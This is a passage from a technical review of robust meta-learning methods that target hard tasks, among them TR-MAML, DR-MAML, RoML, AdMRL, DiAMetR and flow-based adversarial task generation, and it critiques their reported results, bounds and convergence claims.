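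One figure in this table needs a correction. Wang and colleagues give TR-MAML's worst error with five points as 2.28, but the 2020 preprint by Collins and colleagues gives 2.82. Both report the same uncertainty (0.35) and the same mean errors for TR-MAML, so someone probably swapped two digits while copying. With 2.28, TR-MAML's worst error is 22% below DR-MAML's, a substantial gain in return for its worse average performance. With 2.82, the gap is only 3%, far smaller than the uncertainty of 0.46 in DR-MAML's own figure, so TR-MAML sacrifices average performance for almost no benefit.

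Training on hard tasks also lowered the mean error, probably because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the mix of tasks shifts between training and testing. This shift favours any method that gives more weight to tall curves. When tall curves make up 17% of the updates, the most the cap allows, the average amplitude in the updates doubles to roughly 1.6. The result therefore does not show that tail training avoids raising the mean error when the test tasks resemble the training tasks.

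A second experiment is more informative about that case. Wang and colleagues applied the same objective to a conditional neural process (CNP), a network that takes the support set as input and predicts a mean and an uncertainty for each new point. They trained and tested it on random curves from the same generator. The table gives the log-likelihood per point (higher is better).

| Training objective | Mean | Worst curve | Worst 50% |
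|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | −0.22 | −1.35 | −0.50 |
| Worst-case risk | −0.80 | −1.08 | −0.87 |
| Tail risk, worst 50% | −0.21 | −0.74 | −0.37 |

Tail training improved results on the hard curves without worsening the mean, even when the task mix did not shift. Worst-case training did poorly, and the tail-trained learner beat it even on the worst curve. The same happened when a simulated robot had to find a goal on a plane. The worst reward per step was −81.3 for TR-MAML, compared with −46.9 for MAML and −46.7 for DR-MAML. An objective that depends on one task at a time can make training so unstable that it fails to improve the worst case.

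DR-MAML does better than group DRO in every column, most clearly on the worst task with five points (2.91 against 3.57). Group DRO's exponential weights do not target the tail risk exactly, so the comparison is partly between two objectives. The constant in the exponent also matters, because a small one concentrates the weight on the hardest task and a large one brings back the plain average.

### Images, and where TR-MAML wins

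The next table gives test accuracy in per cent for learners that saw one example per class. The worst task is the worst new alphabet for Omniglot and the worst of four groups of new classes for mini-ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Measure | MAML | TR-MAML | DR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5 characters | Mean | 93.5 | 93.1 | 93.7 |
| | Worst | 82.5 | 85.3 | 84.1 |
| | Worst 50% | 91.6 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
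| Omniglot, 20 characters | Mean | 67.6 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| | Worst | 49.7 | 58.4 | 51.0 |
| | Worst 50% | 60.4 | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| mini-ImageNet, 5 classes | Mean | 46.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| | Worst | 44.7 | 45.9 | 47.1 |
| | Worst 50% | 44.6 | 46.6 | 47.5 |

With 20 characters, TR-MAML beat DR-MAML by 7.4 points on the worst alphabet. It also scored higher on the worst half, which DR-MAML is designed to improve. The gap was larger on the training alphabets, where TR-MAML scored 82.4% on the worst one and DR-MAML scored 57.9%.

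The cap on the weights may explain this. TR-MAML drew every alphabet equally often. The description in Wang and colleagues suggests that DR-MAML, like MAML, drew every set of characters equally often, which almost excludes small alphabets when each set has 20 characters. A tail of 50% can at most double a task's share of training, so an alphabet that almost never appears stays almost absent, however hard it is. A tail objective therefore protects rare tasks only if they are sampled often enough to appear in the batches, and a user who cares about them may also have to change the sampling.

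DR-MAML led on every measure for mini-ImageNet, but some of its lead over TR-MAML may come from differences in code. The means and worst accuracies for MAML and TR-MAML are identical to those in the TR-MAML study, whereas Wang and colleagues built their image experiments on a different code base. The MAML figures also seem to mix sources, because accuracy on the worst half (44.6%) is below accuracy on the worst group (44.7%), which is impossible within a single set of measurements. Group DRO weights, which Wang and colleagues tested themselves, reached a mean of 49.1% and a worst accuracy of 46.6%. Both figures exceed TR-MAML's and are within half a point of DR-MAML's. A run of plain MAML in the same code would show how much of the lead comes from the code.

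The tail also cannot be much narrower with such small batches. When Wang and colleagues reduced the tail on mini-ImageNet below half of the tasks, accuracy fell sharply on all three measures, which they attribute to unstable optimisation and poor thresholds. Under the rounding in their published loss function, any tail between 25% and 50% means that each update uses only one task from a batch of four. On sine curves, where batches were larger, results changed little until the tail was narrower than about 20%, when they became closer to TR-MAML's results.

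### Training as a game

Lv and colleagues tried to give DR-MAML a firmer theory and a better threshold. They describe training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses a subset of tasks with total probability ρ to raise the loss, and the follower adjusts θ to lower it. Their solution is an equilibrium, which they interpret as a point where the leader cannot find a harder subset for the follower.

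Minimising tail risk means finding the θ whose hardest subset has the lowest loss. Lv and colleagues reverse this order and define the equilibrium by finding the subset whose lowest achievable loss is highest, which can give a different result. Take again the two tasks with losses F₁ = θ² and F₂ = (θ − 2)² + 1, and let the tail contain one task. The first task's loss can fall to 0 and the second's only to 1, so the leader chooses the second task and the follower responds with θ = 2. The first task then has a loss of 4 and is the harder one, which contradicts the interpretation that the leader chooses the hardest subset. The lowest tail risk is about 1.56, at θ = 1.25.

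In this example, the difference would disappear if the leader could choose mixtures of subsets, because both losses are convex. The set of choices that Lv and colleagues define excludes such mixtures, because a mixture of two different subsets covers more tasks than either subset. The set is therefore not convex, although they claim it is. The capped reweightings described earlier do form a convex set, so using them instead would fix the problem here, but not for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

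The algorithm does better than the definition, because DR-MAML moves θ towards the right answer, 1.25. Below 1.25 the second task is harder and training on it raises θ, while above 1.25 the first task is harder and training on it lowers θ. But with a fixed step size, θ keeps jumping back and forth across 1.25, because the hardest subset changes abruptly there.

The convergence theorem of Lv and colleagues rules out such jumps by assumption. It considers a run that is already approaching an equilibrium and shows that each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most

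‖I − λH‖ + λ β₁ β₂

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the equilibrium, β₁ limits how fast the gradient changes with the chosen subset, and β₂ limits how fast the hardest subset changes with θ. If the factor is 0.9, the distance falls to a tenth of its initial value in 22 steps. The factor is below one only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and the theorem also assumes that the leader finds the exact hardest subset. With many similar tasks, the subset may change gradually enough for the theorem to describe the method fairly well, but choosing from a batch of four tasks is far from an exact search.

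### A bound for new tasks, and a smoother threshold

DR-MAML originally came without a guarantee for new tasks. Lv and colleagues supply one for tasks from the hard part of the training distribution. With probability at least 1 − ε,

T ≤ T̂ + √(2(L²(1 − ρ)/ρ + V) ln(1/ε) / B) + 2L ln(1/ε) / (3ρB) + L(1 − ρ)/ρ

T is the true tail risk, T̂ is its estimate from B tasks, L is the largest possible loss and V is the variance of the losses in the tail. The second and third terms shrink as B grows, but the last term does not. The last term equals L for the worst 50% of tasks and 2.3L for the worst 30%, so at both levels used in the experiments the bound is higher than the largest possible loss and gives no information.

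The last term arises because Lv and colleagues define T̂ as the sum of the tail losses divided by the size of the whole batch, B, although the tail contains only ρB tasks. Dividing by ρB instead removes this term if the true threshold is known. With 50 tasks, the worst 30% and 95% confidence, the remaining terms still add up to about two thirds of L. The derivation also treats θ as fixed before the tasks are drawn, so the bound describes how well one can evaluate a finished learner on fresh tasks. It does not limit overfitting during training or cover tasks outside the support of the training distribution.

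The paper's practical contribution is DR-MAML+, which differs from DR-MAML only in how it estimates the threshold. DR-MAML takes the threshold from the sorted losses in the batch. DR-MAML+ instead uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over each loss and adds the curves to form a smooth distribution, and takes the threshold from that. Because this estimate uses all the losses in the batch, it depends less on the one or two near the cut-off.

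Lv and colleagues state that the smooth estimate has an error of order h/√(B log B), where h is the width of the bell curves, compared with 1/√B for the sorted losses. This cannot be right in general, because as h shrinks to zero, the stated error also falls to zero, while the smooth estimate turns into the ordinary one, which has an error of order 1/√B. The proof requires a kernel that stays above some positive constant everywhere, and no bell curve does. Smoothing can still help in practice, but the evidence has to come from measurements.

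The measured gains are small but mostly consistent:

| Benchmark | Measure | DR-MAML | DR-MAML+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 5 points (error) | Mean | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| | Worst task | 2.91 | 2.78 |
| | Worst 30% | 1.76 | 1.65 |
| Sine, 10 points (error) | Mean | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| | Worst task | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| | Worst 30% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| mini-ImageNet test (accuracy, %) | Mean | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| | Worst group | 47.1 | 47.2 |
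| | Worst 50% | 47.5 | 48.1 |

The clearest improvement is with five support points, where the tail error fell by 6% and the reported deviations are only 0.02. With ten points, the tail error barely changed and the mean got worse. Lv and colleagues also measured the thresholds directly and found smaller errors with smoothing, although their reference value came from only 100 sampled tasks.

The type of learner can matter more than either refinement. In the same paper, a plain CNP trained on expected risk had a mean error of 0.09 on sine curves with five points, about a tenth of DR-MAML's. Its worst error was still 2.71, and the tail objective with the smoother threshold improved results on the hard tasks despite the low average. It cut the worst error to 1.47, although that figure varied by 0.90 between runs, and reduced the error on the worst 30% of tasks from 0.24 to 0.17.

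### Identifying unknown systems

The most careful study of this approach's drawbacks comes from control engineering. Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025), in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*, trained a transformer with 5.5 million parameters to predict how an unknown system responds to an input signal. Each task is one simulated system, made of a linear filter, a fixed nonlinear function and another linear filter. To adapt to a new system, the model reads 400 time steps of its inputs and outputs as the support set, without taking any gradient steps. It then predicts 100 steps of output for a new input. The simulator adds the same small amount of noise to every output, so some tasks are harder because their systems are harder to predict, not because their data are noisier.

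After 100,000 ordinary updates, Rufolo and colleagues continued training in two ways. Standard training used all 32 systems drawn for each update, while robust training drew 80 and used only the 32 (40%) with the highest losses. They define α in their equations as the share of systems left out, but report this setting as α = 0.4, which is the share kept.

Both models trained on white noise input. The tests used 20,000 systems and three types of input signal: white noise, a sum of sine waves (a multisine), and a random signal that switches between two levels. White noise would practically never produce the last two, so no reweighting of the training tasks covers them. Each cell of the table gives the root mean square error over all systems, then over the worst 40%.

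| Training | Updates | Hours | White noise | Multisine | Two-level signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 million | 17.3 | 0.088 / 0.173 | 0.151 / 0.292 | 0.232 / 0.604 |
| Standard | 1.22 million | 29 | 0.075 / 0.141 | 0.132 / 0.253 | 0.342 / 0.810 |
| Standard | 1.75 million | 40 | 0.065 / 0.121 | 0.119 / 0.232 | 0.365 / 0.854 |
| Robust | 0.70 million | 29 | 0.070 / 0.129 | 0.130 / 0.240 | 0.223 / 0.547 |

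With the same number of updates, robust training reduced the white-noise error by 20% on average and by 25% in the tail, but it took 29 hours instead of 17.3 because it has to simulate and evaluate all 80 systems. When standard training also ran for 29 hours, the advantage shrank to 7% on average and 9% in the tail.

The longest standard run generated 56 million systems, as many as the robust run, and did better on white noise and multisines, even in the tail. If simulated systems are scarce and the test tasks resemble the training tasks, using every system is better than discarding the easy ones. If time is scarce, robust training is slightly better.

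The two-level signal gives the opposite result. The longest standard run had an error of 0.365, compared with 0.223 for robust training. Rufolo and colleagues attribute this to meta-overfitting, in which a learner becomes too specialised in its training tasks. However, standard training had an error of only 0.232 after 0.70 million updates and got worse from there, so most of the difference comes from the number of updates, not the choice of tasks. Stopping standard training early would have removed nearly all of the difference, but errors on the other two signals would have been higher. The robust run had low errors on all three signals. A longer run could show whether it would also deteriorate after 1.75 million updates.

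Starting with ordinary updates and then switching to robust training gave about the same accuracy as robust training from the beginning, and took 32 hours instead of 40. An untrained model does badly on every task, so its losses are little help in identifying the hard ones. The choice of loss for ranking tasks had a larger effect on accuracy. The main experiments used a loss that also scores the model's uncertainty estimates. When Rufolo and colleagues used plain prediction error instead, the white-noise error rose from 0.070 to 0.079 and the tail error on the two-level signal rose from 0.547 to 0.679.

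They also trained on the worst 20% of tasks instead of the worst 40%, which lowered the tail error on all three signals, most of all on the two-level signal, from 0.547 to 0.492. The mean error on that signal rose from 0.223 to 0.252. This run also drew 160 systems per update instead of 80, so the worst 20% came from a larger pool. On recordings from a real electronic circuit, training on the worst 20% gave worse predictions overall but better ones where the input grew stronger than any in the circuit's support data. The error there was 0.024 volts, compared with 0.028 for the worst 40% and 0.030 for the worst 60%.

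## Hard tasks in meta-reinforcement learning

Discarding easy tasks is most wasteful when trying each task takes a lot of resources, as it usually does in reinforcement learning, where a learner acts in an environment and improves by collecting rewards. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), each task is a separate environment, such as a simulated robot with a particular mass. The learner has to infer which environment it is in from what it observes over a few attempts, or episodes. The total reward from an episode is the return, and a low return takes the place of a high loss.

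Greenberg and colleagues score a learner by its average return over all its episodes on a task, including the early ones, when it still knows little about the environment. They apply the tail objective to tasks, not episodes, so the learner should maximise its average expected return over the worst fraction of tasks. If tasks differ in a robot's mass, and the robot falls over in one episode out of ten at every mass, then none of the tasks is hard in this sense, because its expected return is the same on all of them.

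### Training on the lowest returns only

Their simpler method, CVaR-ML, is the meta-RL counterpart of DR-MAML. It draws a batch of tasks, runs the learner on each, and passes only the tasks with the lowest returns to an ordinary meta-RL algorithm. Because it only filters the data, it works with any such algorithm.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a filter like this can distort the gradient. Policy gradient methods make the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to R − b, where R is the return and b is a baseline that reduces noise. The baseline usually comes from a critic, a network that predicts the return. If the learner uses every episode, the choice of baseline makes no difference to the average gradient. If it uses only episodes with returns below a cut-off, the baseline adds the term

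−b ∇P(the return is below the cut-off)

This term is nonzero because changing the policy changes how often episodes fall below the cut-off. Only a baseline equal to the cut-off gives the correct gradient, and a bad baseline can reverse the gradient's direction.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the filter selects whole tasks. The policy does not affect how often a task is drawn, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes on that task sum to one under any policy, so the extra term is zero for any baseline. CVaR-ML can therefore use a critic. The proof assumes that the filter selects tasks by their expected return, that returns have a continuous distribution, that the expected return changes continuously from task to task, and that the baseline does not depend on the policy's parameters.

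The experiments relax this last assumption by judging each task on a single trial of a few episodes. Suppose all tasks are identical and offer a safe strategy that always returns 3 and a risky one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The risky strategy is better, with an expected return of 5. But if the learner tries both equally often and keeps the worst half of its trials, it keeps all the risky trials that returned 0 and none that returned 10, so the safe strategy looks better. Averaging many trials of each task before filtering would solve this problem but would require many more episodes. How much the problem matters depends on how much of the variation in returns comes from luck and how much from differences between tasks.

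CVaR-ML also discards most of its data. If it keeps the worst 5% of tasks, 19 out of 20 trials do not contribute to the update, and the gradient's variance is about 20 times as high as with the full batch. Small batches are a problem, as they were for DR-MAML, because a batch of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of containing none of the hardest 5%.

### Sampling hard tasks more often

Robust Meta RL (RoML), the main method in the paper, tries to draw hard tasks in the first place. It needs a task identifier, such as the robot's mass, and a family of distributions over it that includes the original task distribution. RoML repeats four steps:

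1. Draw most of the batch from the current sampling distribution and the rest from the original one.
2. Run the learner on these tasks and train it on all of them.
3. Set a cut-off at the return that separates the worst 5% of tasks under the original distribution, or the worst 20% of the batch if that return is higher.
4. Fit the sampling distribution to the tasks below the cut-off, giving each a weight equal to its original probability divided by its current one.

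The last two steps are a version of the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for sampling rare events. Suppose tasks differ in their amount of rain, which originally follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If the two worst tasks in the first batch have rain of 2 and 3, the sampler's mean becomes 2.5. If the two worst tasks in the next batch have rain of 4 and 6, they get weights of 0.23 and 0.07, because the sampler now draws heavy rain more often than it originally occurred. The new mean is therefore the weighted average, 4.5, rather than the unweighted average, 5. The weights keep the sampler from shifting towards ever rarer amounts of rain.

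If more rain always makes a task harder, the exponential distribution closest to the hardest 5% of tasks has a mean of 4. About 47% of the tasks drawn from it belong to that hardest 5%. RoML also trains on the remaining, easier tasks with full weight, so its objective includes both tail and ordinary tasks, which may help to preserve average performance. The training step does not filter trials by their returns, so it avoids favouring the safe strategy in the example above, although luck can still affect which tasks the sampler draws next.

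The hard tasks RoML can find are limited by the family of distributions it samples from. For the robots, Greenberg and colleagues chose beta distributions whose two parameters sum to 2, which can favour one end of a range but not both ends or the middle. If very light and very heavy robots were both hard to control, the sampler could not concentrate on both. Choosing a family is harder still when tasks are sets of image classes, because there is no obvious sense in which one set is close to another. RoML also requires control over which tasks the learner trains on, which is easy in a simulator but may not be possible elsewhere.

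### Gains in the tail and losses on average

Greenberg and colleagues added their methods, CVaR-ML and RoML, to two existing algorithms, VariBAD and PEARL. VariBAD learns to maintain a belief about which task it faces, while PEARL infers a compact description of the task from recent experience. In a small navigation problem, an agent could reach its goal by a short bridge or a longer, safer route, and rain made movements on the bridge unpredictable. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell off. With CVaR-ML or RoML aimed at the worst 1% of tasks, it learned to take the long route, and it learned this faster with RoML. Once RoML's agent consistently took the long route, rain no longer affected its return, and the task sampler drifted back towards the original task distribution.

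The larger tests used simulated running robots: a two-legged cheetah, a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". Depending on the environment, the tasks varied in target speed or location, body mass, or either three or ten physical properties at once. Each trial lasted two episodes of 200 steps. The table shows returns before and after adding RoML, averaged over 30 training runs with 1,000 test tasks each.

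| Environment | Base algorithm | Worst 5% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | VariBAD | −202 → −184 | −82 → −95 |
| Cheetah, mass | VariBAD | 1072 → 1259 | 1558 → 1581 |
| Cheetah, three properties | VariBAD | 835 → 935 | 1616 → 1582 |
| Cheetah, ten properties (a) | VariBAD | 1126 → 1227 | 1893 → 1819 |
| Humanoid, mass | VariBAD | 1283 → 1378 | 1645 → 1580 |
| Ant, mass | VariBAD | 1370 → 1385 | 1473 → 1475 |
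| Cheetah, mass | PEARL | 1115 → 1186 | 1726 → 1553 |
| Cheetah, three properties | PEARL | 800 → 808 | 1655 → 1437 |

RoML raised the tail return in all 18 combinations of environment and algorithm, although some gains were negligible, such as a rise from 1140 to 1141. The mean return rose in five combinations and fell in the other 13. With VariBAD, the drop in the mean was usually small, at most 4% in the environments with positive returns, and the gain in the tail was often larger. The trade-off was worse with PEARL. On the cheetah with three varying properties, its tail return rose by 8 points while its mean return fell by 218, or 13%.

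The test tasks were new draws from the original training distribution, and the experiments did not include robots outside the training range. The tail return is a lower bound on the mean return if that distribution is reweighted so that no task becomes more than 20 times as likely.

CVaR-ML failed in every cheetah environment. When mass varied, its mean return was 113, compared with 1558 for plain VariBAD, and longer training did not help. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that discarding tasks left too few in each update. Selecting unlucky trials may also have hurt performance.

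A fixed list of hard tasks does not work well either. In one test, Greenberg and colleagues replaced RoML's sampler with one that drew 100 tasks at the start, kept the five with the lowest returns, and used those for the rest of training. The resulting learner's tail return was below plain VariBAD's in three of four environments and practically equal in the fourth. Five tasks may have been too few, and the sampler chose them using the returns of an untrained learner, a problem already seen in system identification.

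RoML also reduced the loss on the worst 5% of sine curves when added to MAML. Greenberg and colleagues varied the curves' frequency as well, because the usual version of the task was too simple to produce a conflict between reducing the average loss and reducing the loss on the hardest curves. The sampler quickly learned to draw high-amplitude curves more often. It drew higher frequencies slightly more often, and phase had no effect. This is consistent with what Collins and colleagues had found about which curves are hard.

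### The gap to the best achievable return

A low return can mean that the learner has done badly or that nothing better is possible. Regret, already suggested as a remedy for noisy tasks, separates the two. Here it is the gap between the best achievable return and the learner's own. Consider a robot that must run at one of two speeds, one of which is physically impossible:

| | Best achievable return | Learner X | Learner Y |
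|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible speed | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Reachable speed | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Lowest return | | 9 | 8 |
| Largest gap | | 60 | 10 |

X's hardest task by raw return is the impossible speed, so a worst-case method based on raw return would keep training X on that task even though X could gain only one more point. It would also rank X above Y, because X's lowest return is 9 and Y's is 8. A method based on the gap would instead train X on the reachable speed, where X could gain 60 points, and would rank Y above X.

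Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, built a method, AdMRL, around the largest gap. In their setting, all tasks share the same physics and differ only in what they reward, and the learner knows the reward function of every task. The meta-learner is a learned simulator of the physics. To adapt to a new task, it trains a policy inside this simulator, which requires no new experience in the real environment. If φ stands for the simulator's parameters, AdMRL solves

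min over φ of max over τ of [ best return on τ − return on τ of the policy trained in simulator φ ]

For each training task, AdMRL trains a policy in the simulator, then collects real experience and uses it to improve both the simulator and the policy. The improved policy's return serves as the estimate of the best achievable return. AdMRL then changes the task, for example by raising the target speed, in the direction that increases the gap fastest.

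That direction is hard to find because changing the target speed also changes the policy. Differentiating through all of policy training would be very slow, so Lin and colleagues instead use the fact that the gradient of the simulated return is zero at the best policy and must remain zero as the task changes. If H contains the second derivatives of the simulated return with respect to the policy parameters, and M the mixed derivatives with respect to policy and task parameters, the best policy's parameters change with the task parameters at the rate −H⁻¹M. Calculating this takes little compute compared with training the policy.

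AdMRL trained on 10 or 20 tasks, while PEARL and MAML each trained on 150. It needed at most 0.8 million steps of real experience, compared with 2.5 million for PEARL and 80 million for MAML. It also had higher average returns than both, even before collecting any data on the test task. However, the comparison favours AdMRL because it uses a known reward function, which MAML and PEARL cannot do.

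In a fairer comparison, Lin and colleagues kept the learned simulator and changed only how the 20 training tasks were chosen. They tested AdMRL against uniform and Gaussian sampling on a grid of target velocities. Both random methods left large gaps at the edges of the range, where the ant has to run fastest. AdMRL soon began training on tasks at these edges and had a smaller worst-case gap. Its advantage was also clear on a cheetah whose reward depended on 18 parameters, where a few random draws are unlikely to include the worst tasks.

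AdMRL also did better outside the training range. After training on velocities between −3 and 3 in each direction, it had smaller gaps than random sampling on tasks at the boundary of the range from −5 to 5, and its simulator predicted the ant's movements there more accurately. This is probably because the hardest training tasks were also the closest to the new tasks, so they provided experience of fast running. The same method might not help with a new task that falls in an untrained region between easy and hard tasks. Comparing AdMRL with a simple rule that draws every training task from the edge of the training range would show how much of the benefit comes from the adversary.

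Regret also has drawbacks. It requires an estimate of the best achievable return, and if training on a difficult but learnable task fails, the estimate will be too low and the task will look impossible. Regret also depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards for the reachable speed were 100 times smaller, X's gap there would be 0.6 and the impossible speed would again look more urgent. Lin and colleagues mention using the ratio of the two returns instead, which would remove this problem but makes little sense when the best return is zero or negative.

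The gap also compares the learner with a specialist that already knows its task. A learner that has to search for a hidden target will always do worse than this specialist, however well it searches, so some regret is unavoidable. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead compares the learner with the best possible meta-learner, which faces the same uncertainty. But this second gap is an average over tasks, so it does not identify the task on which the learner could improve most.

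### Choosing the level of robustness after training

All these methods require users to decide in advance how much robustness they want, although users rarely know how the test tasks will differ from the training tasks. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) postpones this decision with DiAMetR, a method that trains several policies for distribution shifts of different sizes and selects among them once the test tasks arrive.

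They illustrate the cost of a wrong choice with an agent that searches for a hidden goal. If it tries goal g with probability π(g) each time, it needs 1/π(g) tries on average, and the best search probabilities are proportional to the square root of each goal's frequency. Suppose there are 50 common goals and 50 rare ones, and the rare goals together make up 2% of training. Their formula gives the following average numbers of tries:

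| Share of rare goals the policy prepares for | 2% rare in testing | 20% rare | 50% rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64 | 126 | 229 |
| 20% | 77 | 90 | 113 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Preparing for too small a shift greatly reduces performance if the rare goals become common, and preparing for too large a shift does the same if nothing changes. If the rare goals never occur in training, a policy that prepares for no shift never finds them because it never looks for them. But the middle policy is within 20% of the best in every column, so several policies are clearly worthwhile only when the possible shifts vary widely.

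DiAMetR trains nine policies, each against an adversary that can change the task distribution up to a limit ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training distribution to the new one. With ε = 0, the adversary cannot change the distribution. With ε = 0.05, it can raise the share of the hardest 10% of tasks to about 22%, and with ε = 0.4, the highest limit for reweighted tasks, to about 52%. Ajay and colleagues define the objective in terms of regret, but in their training algorithm the adversary lowers return instead of raising regret. It could therefore waste training on impossible tasks, and only ε limits how far it can shift the distribution towards them.

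DiAMetR has a second version for tasks outside the support of the training distribution. It learns a model that turns a short vector of random numbers into a task, and the adversary shifts the distribution of these vectors to generate new tasks. The model has a good deal of prior knowledge built in. In navigation, for example, it assumes that each task rewards the agent for being near a single location. A more generic model gave worse results, so this version depends on the designer knowing how tasks are likely to vary.

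At test time, DiAMetR treats the choice among its nine policies as a multi-armed bandit problem. It draws a test task, runs one policy on it for one or two episodes, and uses the return to update its estimate for that policy. After 250 trials, it should mostly be using the best policy. Ajay and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which normally chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, but they describe choosing policies in proportion to their estimated returns. That rule would not settle on one policy. For example, it would keep splitting trials 57% to 43% between two policies with average returns of 0.8 and 0.6.

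In the main out-of-support test, an ant had to find targets up to 0.5 units away in training and up to 0.7 units away in testing. Other tests involved stronger wind, more distant objects and blocks that a robot arm had to push further. Ajay and colleagues compared DiAMetR with three standard meta-RL algorithms, including VariBAD, and let them continue training for 250 trials on the test tasks. DiAMetR matched or beat them on the original tasks and did better on the shifted ones. Its performance declined more slowly than theirs as the shift grew, so its lead widened. The extra training hardly helped the other algorithms.

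The theory does not explain all of this success. In the tests with reweighted tasks, all the targets lay within a narrow ring, so most training tasks had zero probability under the test distribution. The KL divergence from the training distribution to such a test distribution is therefore infinite, which exceeds the limit of 0.4. The outermost ring, from 0.65 to 0.7, contains only about two of 200 training tasks on average. In these experiments, training against moderate shifts evidently helped with much larger ones, but the theory does not guarantee this.

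Choosing among the policies usually worked better than using a single policy with a middle level of robustness, and the most robust policy did poorly when the shift was small. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* reports an exception in its appendix, where a single middle level did as well as choosing when the ant was rewarded at every step for getting closer to its target. A variant with more specialised policies, each trained on its own range of distances, succeeded almost every time when the test targets lay in separate rings, but did no better than standard meta-RL when the test mixed familiar and more distant targets.

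DiAMetR therefore answers the objection well if its users can run the 250 trials. For a simple simulated robot, these took 30,000 steps, while learning the test tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning took more than a million. But all the trials take place on test tasks, and some use unsuitable policies, which would be unacceptable for a medical treatment. The method also would not help somebody who faces a single new task. Finally, DiAMetR selects for the highest average return, so it may pick a policy that fails badly on a few tasks.

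### Comparisons since 2025

Recent tests confirm both the strengths and the drawbacks of RoML. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran RoML with PEARL on two of the original cheetah environments and compared it with two newer methods, model predictive task sampling (MPTS) and their own PDTS. Both newer methods predict which tasks will be hard before running them. The table gives the return on the worst 5% of tasks.

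| Environment | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three properties | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Cheetah, mass | 1118 | 1197 | 1209 | 1296 |

RoML's gains over PEARL were 8 and 79 points, close to the 8 and 71 points in the original experiments. The newer methods did better in both environments, although MPTS was only slightly ahead when mass varied. Qu and colleagues also tested methods that run extra tasks and discard the easy ones, as CVaR-ML does. With MAML as the base algorithm, these methods had difficulty improving tail performance and reduced average return more than the alternatives did.

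Mean return matters as much for this comparison. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025), which introduced MPTS, also found that RoML gave up some average performance to improve its worst case. When the cheetah's mass varied, MPTS's mean return was about 10% above RoML's, roughly the amount by which RoML had reduced PEARL's mean return in the original experiments. Both comparisons come from developers of rival methods, but their results for RoML agree well with those of Greenberg and colleagues. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) has since improved on MPTS in robot control. Qu and colleagues did not include AdMRL or DiAMetR, so it is unknown how either would compare with the newer samplers on the same robots.

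## An adversary that learns which tasks to generate

*Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to generate the meta-learner's tasks. This adversary outputs task identifiers, such as the amplitude and phase of a sine curve, and learns to generate more of those on which the meta-learner does badly. The MAML version of the method is called AR-MAML. By contrast, TR-MAML and DR-MAML only reweight or discard tasks they have already drawn, and RoML can only find hard tasks that its chosen family of distributions can describe.

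### Warping one distribution into another

The adversary is a normalising flow, a network that turns draws from a simple distribution into draws from a more complicated one. It applies a smooth, invertible function T to each draw u. If p₀ is the original density, the density of the result x = T(u) is

p(x) = p₀(u) / |det J(u)|

Here J is the matrix of partial derivatives of T. The absolute value of its determinant measures how much T expands a small region around u. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains that the region contains the same total probability before and after T is applied, so the density falls where T expands space and rises where T compresses it.

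Suppose amplitudes are spread evenly between 0 and 5, with a density of 0.2, and T(u) = √(5u). Near u = 5, T halves distances, so the density at amplitude 5 doubles to 0.4. Near u = 0.2, T stretches distances by a factor of 2.5, so the density at T(0.2) = 1 falls to 0.08. Tall curves become more common, although the range is still 0 to 5.

Papamakarios and colleagues show that flows can in principle represent almost any well-behaved distribution. The flow in AR-MAML is much simpler, with two "planar" layers that have ten adjustable numbers in total, followed by a rescaling step. Each layer divides the plane of identifiers along a straight line and scales areas by a different factor on each side. If the original distribution is uniform, the generated one can therefore have at most four density levels for a given rescaling.

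### One round of the game

If φ stands for the flow's parameters and p_φ for the distribution it generates, the two models play the game

min over θ of max over φ of E[R(θ, τ)] − λ KL(p₀ ‖ p_φ)

with τ drawn from p_φ. The meta-learner moves first and the adversary responds, the reverse of the order in the Stackelberg analysis of DR-MAML. The second term is a penalty for straying from the original distribution, measured by the same KL divergence that limits the adversary in DiAMetR. A training round has four steps:

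1. Draw K identifiers from the original distribution, pass them through the flow and build the resulting tasks.
2. Adapt to each task and measure its query loss.
3. Move θ to lower the average query loss, as in ordinary MAML.
4. After every few rounds, update the flow as well.

The learner's gradient is the plain average of the gradients of all K tasks. The flow moves in the direction

(1/K) Σₖ (Lₖ − L̄) ∇ ln p_φ(τₖ) + (λ/K) Σₖ ∇ ln p_φ(uₖ)

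where Lₖ is the loss on task τₖ, L̄ is the batch average and uₖ is the original draw that became τₖ. If three tasks have losses of 3, 1 and 0.5, the average is 1.5 and the multipliers are 1.5, −0.5 and −1. The flow therefore makes tasks like the first more likely and tasks like the other two less likely. The second sum raises the probability of the original draws, which pulls the flow back towards where it started. This update needs the flow's density but no derivatives of the loss with respect to the task, so it also works with a simulator that nobody can differentiate.

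### How strong the adversary should be

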